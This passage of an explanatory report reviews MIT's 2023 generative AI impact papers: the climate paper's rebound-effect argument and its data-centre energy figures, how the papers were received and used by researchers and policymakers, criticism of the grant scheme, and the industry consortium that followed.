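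The manufacturing paper, *From Automation to Augmentation*, came from a project whose leaders included economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Automation means doing people's work for them, while augmentation means helping them do it. The team interviewed manufacturing experts and industry leaders about the weaknesses that the next generation of AI tools should fix. Interviews are a good way to find out what engineers need, but they cannot measure how much a better tool would help.

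### Electricity and the rebound effect

In *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI* (2024), Bashir, Donti and six other MIT researchers argue that more efficient chips and models will not be enough to limit the technology's environmental damage. Efficiency makes AI cheaper to run, so people use more of it, which is known as the rebound effect.

Suppose a data centre answers a million questions a day and uses one watt-hour for each, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours in total. New chips then halve the energy per question. If the number of questions stays the same, the total falls to 500 kilowatt-hours, a saving of 50%. If lower prices raise the number to 1.6 million, the total is 800 kilowatt-hours and the saving is only 20%. If the number more than doubles, the data centre uses more energy than it did before the new chips. At three million questions, for example, it uses 1,500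 kilowatt-hours. Economists call this outcome, in which greater efficiency raises total consumption, the Jevons paradox.

To support their case, Bashir and colleagues cite International Energy Agency figures for data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. The agency estimated that data centres worldwide used 460 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2022 and forecast that they would use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central estimate of just over 800. The capacity of data centres being built in North America doubled during 2023 to 5,341 megawatts. If these ran at full power all year, they would use about 47 TWh, a tenth of the 2022 world total.

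These numbers are uncertain. The 2026 range was a forecast from early 2024, and it depended on cryptocurrency as well as AI. Bashir and colleagues also cite a "conservative" estimate of 204 TWh for 2018, which would mean consumption more than doubled in four years. But they report elsewhere that estimates for 2018 range from about 200 TWh to more than 900 TWh. Part of the apparent increase could come from differences in how researchers counted.

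The best counterargument to the paper's claim comes from its own data. Between 2010 and 2018, data-centre capacity grew sixfold, while electricity use rose only from 194 to 204 TWh. At 2010 levels of efficiency, the same growth would have taken it to about 1,160 TWh, so efficiency gains offset almost all of the increase, though total use still rose.

The growth since then does not prove that efficiency caused it, either. People started using ChatGPT largely because it could do things that earlier software could not. If companies would have built most of their new data centres anyway, better chips have saved a great deal of electricity. To show that efficiency increased total energy use, Bashir and colleagues would need to estimate how much AI people would have used without the efficiency gains, which they do not do. Their more modest claim, that efficiency alone will not reliably reduce total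 use, is much easier to defend. They also want engineers to keep improving efficiency.

One paper proposes weighing the benefits and costs of each use of AI. Assessors would first decide what to compare and which effects to count, then describe what people did before AI, and finally collect data on energy, water, materials and emissions. The method builds on life cycle assessment, which follows a product from raw materials to disposal.

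One example compares an ordinary web search with a search by an imaginary AI system called SearchAId. The assessment counts answering the question, a share of the energy used to train the model, and making and scrapping the hardware. Assessors must also compare how useful the answers are. If an AI search used ten times as much energy as an ordinary search but replaced four of them, it would still use two and a half times as much energy for the same result. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on the time it saved and the quality of the answer. The assessment would then consider wider effects, such as job losses and competition for electricity.

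MIT's *Considering the Environmental Impacts of Generative AI to Spark Responsible Development* (2024) notes that the chemicals project provided ideas for another example, on scientific discovery. In that example, AI might help find a better battery material, which could save far more energy than the AI used to find it. A rule based only on data centres would leave out this potential saving, which is the strongest reason to assess uses separately.

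Bashir and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point. They do not say how to weigh a tonne of carbon against an hour of someone's time, or who could stop a use that fails the test. Assessors would also need data that AI companies mostly keep private, so the plan, like the proposed records of training data, depends on governments requiring disclosure. The EU's AI Act calls for an account of AI systems' emissions but, as Bashir and colleagues point out, does not explicitly limit them.

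## How were the papers received, and what did the call lead to?

MIT News described the climate paper in an explainer that other publications reprinted, so many more people have probably read about the paper than have read it. Much of the collection's publicity was text that MIT wrote and others republished. Researchers and governments have also made some use of the papers, which is better evidence of their value than publicity.

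### Publicity and press coverage

MIT News announced each round with a list of titles and project leaders, and the School of Architecture and Planning reposted the second announcement. Brown summarised ten of the collection's 25 papers for the business school, including some that attracted less attention, such as one on generative AI in American hospitals and one on AI-written cover letters and job postings. She gives each paper a few sentences and criticises none of them.

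Coverage from outside MIT added little. Price's *Preprints of Generative AI Impact Papers* reprinted Kornbluth's letter announcing the papers' release for librarians. Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation, summarised MIT News's first announcement and highlighted the chemicals project, one of whose leaders works at MIT's Jameel Clinic. Total Telecom, a trade publication, mentioned in early 2025 that MIT researchers had published 25 papers on generative AI, but named none of them.

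In the student newspaper, The Tech, *Kornbluth administration provides seed fund for Artificial Intelligence research* gave an account from outside the administration. It explained what a preprint is and that the papers had not been peer reviewed. But it quoted only Kornbluth and MIT News, and it seems to have misread one MIT News passage. The Tech reported that the committee gave priority to proposals with implications "beyond the technology sphere". MIT News had used that phrase when noting how many winning projects had an author from the humanities, arts and social sciences school, not to describe a selection criterion.

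### How the climate paper spread

In January 2025, ten months after the climate paper came out, MIT News published *Explained* (Zewe, 2025), an article on the electricity, water and hardware that generative AI requires. Zewe interviewed two of the paper's authors, Noman Bashir and Elsa Olivetti, and noted that the paper responded to MIT's call. Bashir said that chatbot users get no information about the environmental effects, so they have little incentive to cut back.

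AIhub, a website about AI research, reprinted Zewe's article in February. The trade magazine Electricity and Control (2025) ran it in November, with a link to the impact paper among the references. It isn't clear from the reprints how many readers went on to the paper.

Zewe misreported some of the paper's figures. He gave data centres' annual electricity use in terawatts, which measure power, instead of terawatt-hours, which measure energy. He wrote that consumption would approach 1,050 terawatts by 2026, but that number was the top of the forecast range. He also presented 5,341 megawatts as the power that North American data centres required at the end of 2023, but in the paper this was the capacity of those still under construction.

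The article also left out the rebound effect, which is central to the paper. But Zewe reported the paper's call to weigh AI's full costs against its benefits, and he saved ways of reducing AI's footprint for a second article.

### Use by researchers

The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, lists the paper by Bashir and colleagues in an online library of citations, but this is weak evidence that anyone has built on the paper.

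Later publications by the grant winners are stronger evidence of scholarly value. At least four first-round teams, those working on data provenance, misinformation, Copilot and labelling, published peer-reviewed work related to their impact papers.

The outside reviewers of these publications did not necessarily endorse everything in the preprints. The later article by Wittenberg and colleagues, for example, reported their experiments, so its reviewers did not need to judge the team's earlier advice to platforms and governments. Some of the research also began before MIT's call. Microsoft started its Copilot experiment ten months before Kornbluth and Barnhart sent their letter.

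### Use by policymakers

The best evidence of government use is a November 2024 report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, on AI-made content. NIST explained the labelling team's distinction between process-based and impact-based labels, repeated the team's advice to match a label's wording and tone to its purpose, and warned against treating all AI-made content as harmful.

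NIST credited these ideas to "one academic analysis" and linked to a PDF on the website of MIT's computing college. The file's URL suggests that the college uploaded it in November 2023, four months before the impact papers came out. The team's ideas may therefore have reached NIST without the collection's help, although NIST's bibliography also lists the collection's version among more than a hundred other works.

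The same NIST report describes research on a problem that the labelling experiments could not test. People trusted even honest content less when they saw a notice that its record of origin was incomplete or false than when they saw no record. This supports the team's concern that labels can damage trust in accurate material. NIST concluded that agreement on how to design labels was limited and called for more research. Its report surveys the available techniques but does not require their use.

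The call's intended readers also included other universities, and several projects dealt with education. In The Tech's *President Kornbluth addresses the Trump administration, generative AI* (2025), Kornbluth said that MIT still let instructors set their own rules on using AI in class and was discussing whether to add short AI modules to its core courses. She did not attribute either to the impact papers.

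### Criticism of the scheme

The scheme seems to have drawn little published criticism. The Tech did not report any, and the outside notices only described the papers or the awards. The arrangements still raise some questions, and MIT's public statements answer a few of them.

The grants work out at $5,000 to $7,000 a page. Kornbluth suggested that the money paid for more than writing, telling MIT News that the winning teams would "pursue intensive research". Committee members also expected the papers to lead to much more. This is a good defence of projects that ran experiments or interviewed people. It is harder to apply to papers that mainly reviewed existing research, although those still took researchers' time.

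Almost all the project leaders worked at MIT, as did the people who chose the projects and read the papers before release. MIT kept the scheme internal partly because Dan Huttenlocher, who co-chaired the selection, wanted to encourage collaboration across the university. But this also meant some people had more than one role. In her release letter, Kornbluth thanked Anantha Chandrakasan, then dean of engineering, for guidance in planning the funding. MIT News had listed him as one of the climate project's five leaders. He was not one of the four professors who made the final recommendations, and he is not among the climate paper's eight authors. Even so, a few reviewers from other universities would have made the process look more independent with little extra effort.

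Thomas Tull's donation raises the question of whether he influenced which projects won. MIT named the professors who made the recommendations and did not describe any role for him. In the release letter, Kornbluth gave her reasons for releasing the papers before peer review and clearly identified them as unreviewed. Later journal and conference papers also help address the lack of peer review, but only for a few of the 43 projects.

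### MIT Generative AI Week

MIT held Generative AI Week on campus from November 28 to 30, 2023, while the first-round teams were still writing. Kornbluth (2023), in *Inviting you to MIT Generative AI Week*, told colleagues that she wanted to present MIT research and encourage open discussion of the technology. The week could preview the teams' ideas, but it could not launch the collection, which was unfinished.

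The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the artist Refik Anadol gave the main talks at a full-day symposium, which also had panels on science fiction, applications and ethics. Half-day meetings followed on education, health, creativity and commerce. Leaders of winning projects helped run several of them, including Olivetti for health and the economist Simon Johnson for commerce. According to MIT, the commerce meeting included investors as well as policymakers working on AI legislation. It gave MIT researchers direct contact with policymakers, one of the call's intended audiences, but MIT did not report whether any bill changed as a result.

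On the first evening, MIT screened *Another Body*, a documentary about a college student who finds deepfake pornography of herself online. The panel that discussed it afterward included the film's editor, the head of MIT's Washington office and an undergraduate. The week therefore covered at least one serious harm that none of the 43 project titles mentions. MIT later put many of the week's sessions on YouTube.

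### The MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium

On February 3, 2025, MIT announced a larger programme, the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium, which brings its researchers together with companies. MIT (2025) wrote that the consortium was "established through MIT's Generative AI Week and impact papers". Its six founding members were:

- Analog Devices, a chipmaker
- The Coca-Cola Company
- OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT
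- SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company
- Tata Group, an Indian conglomerate
- TWG Global, an American holding company

The consortium involved several of the same people. Chandrakasan, who had helped plan the seed grants, became its head, and Huttenlocher wrote the three questions that guide it: what people and AI can achieve together, how AI and human behaviour affect each other, and how research across disciplines can make AI better and safer. Vivek Farias, one of the two faculty directors, had co-chaired the commerce symposium during Generative AI Week. It is less clear how far the papers' findings shaped the consortium, because MIT's announcement does not discuss any of them.

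The consortium then invited research proposals. Nearly 250 faculty members submitted 180, according to MIT EECS's *Researchers present bold ideas for AI at MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*. More than 30 of the winners gave five-minute talks at an event on May 13, 2025.

| | 2023 call, both rounds | Consortium's first call |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 128 | 180 |
| Seed grants | 43 | 55, plus several projects funded by member companies |
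| Share awarded seed grants | 34% | 31% |
| Intended result | 10-page public papers | Research on high-impact uses of generative AI |
| Known outside supporters | Thomas Tull | Founding companies |

One of the new projects follows directly from an impact paper. Joseph Paradiso co-led the second-round project on AI in live music, which led to the concert with Jordan Rudess. He and Anna Huang then won a consortium grant to develop "jam_bots", AI systems that improvise with musicians on stage. Other grants funded work on AI tutors for young children learning to read and on a standard way to evaluate cities' climate policies.

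The consortium's aims are more commercial than those of the 2023 call. Kornbluth and Barnhart had asked for advice that governments, universities, industry and the public could use. Companies joined the consortium partly to get help with their own work. Alan Lee of Analog Devices said it would let his firm involve MIT researchers in "problems we care about". SK Telecom hoped to become more competitive, and Tata wanted its companies to adopt AI faster.

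Industry involvement gives academics data and practical problems they would struggle to get otherwise, and companies can put a useful result to work quickly. On the day Kornbluth announced the consortium, she told The Tech that "everything is in flux" in federal policy, including the rules on research funding. She did not connect the two, but company money is more attractive to a university when government grants are uncertain.

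Researchers may pay less attention to questions that the consortium's sponsors have no reason to ask. For example, the papers on data provenance and the environment both depend on AI developers disclosing information they might prefer to keep private, and OpenAI, one such developer, is a founding member. All six founding members are companies rather than unions or consumer groups, even though one impact paper had argued for giving workers a say in how employers use AI. Farias said it made sense for the consortium to be "an open-source initiative". Open publication would help outsiders check the results but would not by itself widen the choice of topics.

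Tull is also connected to one of the founding members, TWG Global. MIT School of Engineering's *Thomas Tull* lists him as the company's co-chairman and a member of the dean's advisory council. Kris Yotam's wiki's *TWG Global*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says he joined the company in 2025. He had already contributed to both rounds of grants by then, so he probably did not give the money on TWG's behalf, and there is no evidence that his donation affected the company's membership.

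The consultancy McKinsey joined the consortium as an adviser later in 2025. That September, hundreds of people attended the consortium's first symposium, described in MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?*. Chandrakasan, by then MIT's provost, opened it, and speakers from Coca-Cola and Analog Devices discussed how businesses use the technology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, addressed the possibility of losing control of AI, which no impact paper's title had mentioned. He said he was not worried about robots escaping human control, because he predicted that engineers would build guardrails that future robots could not get around.
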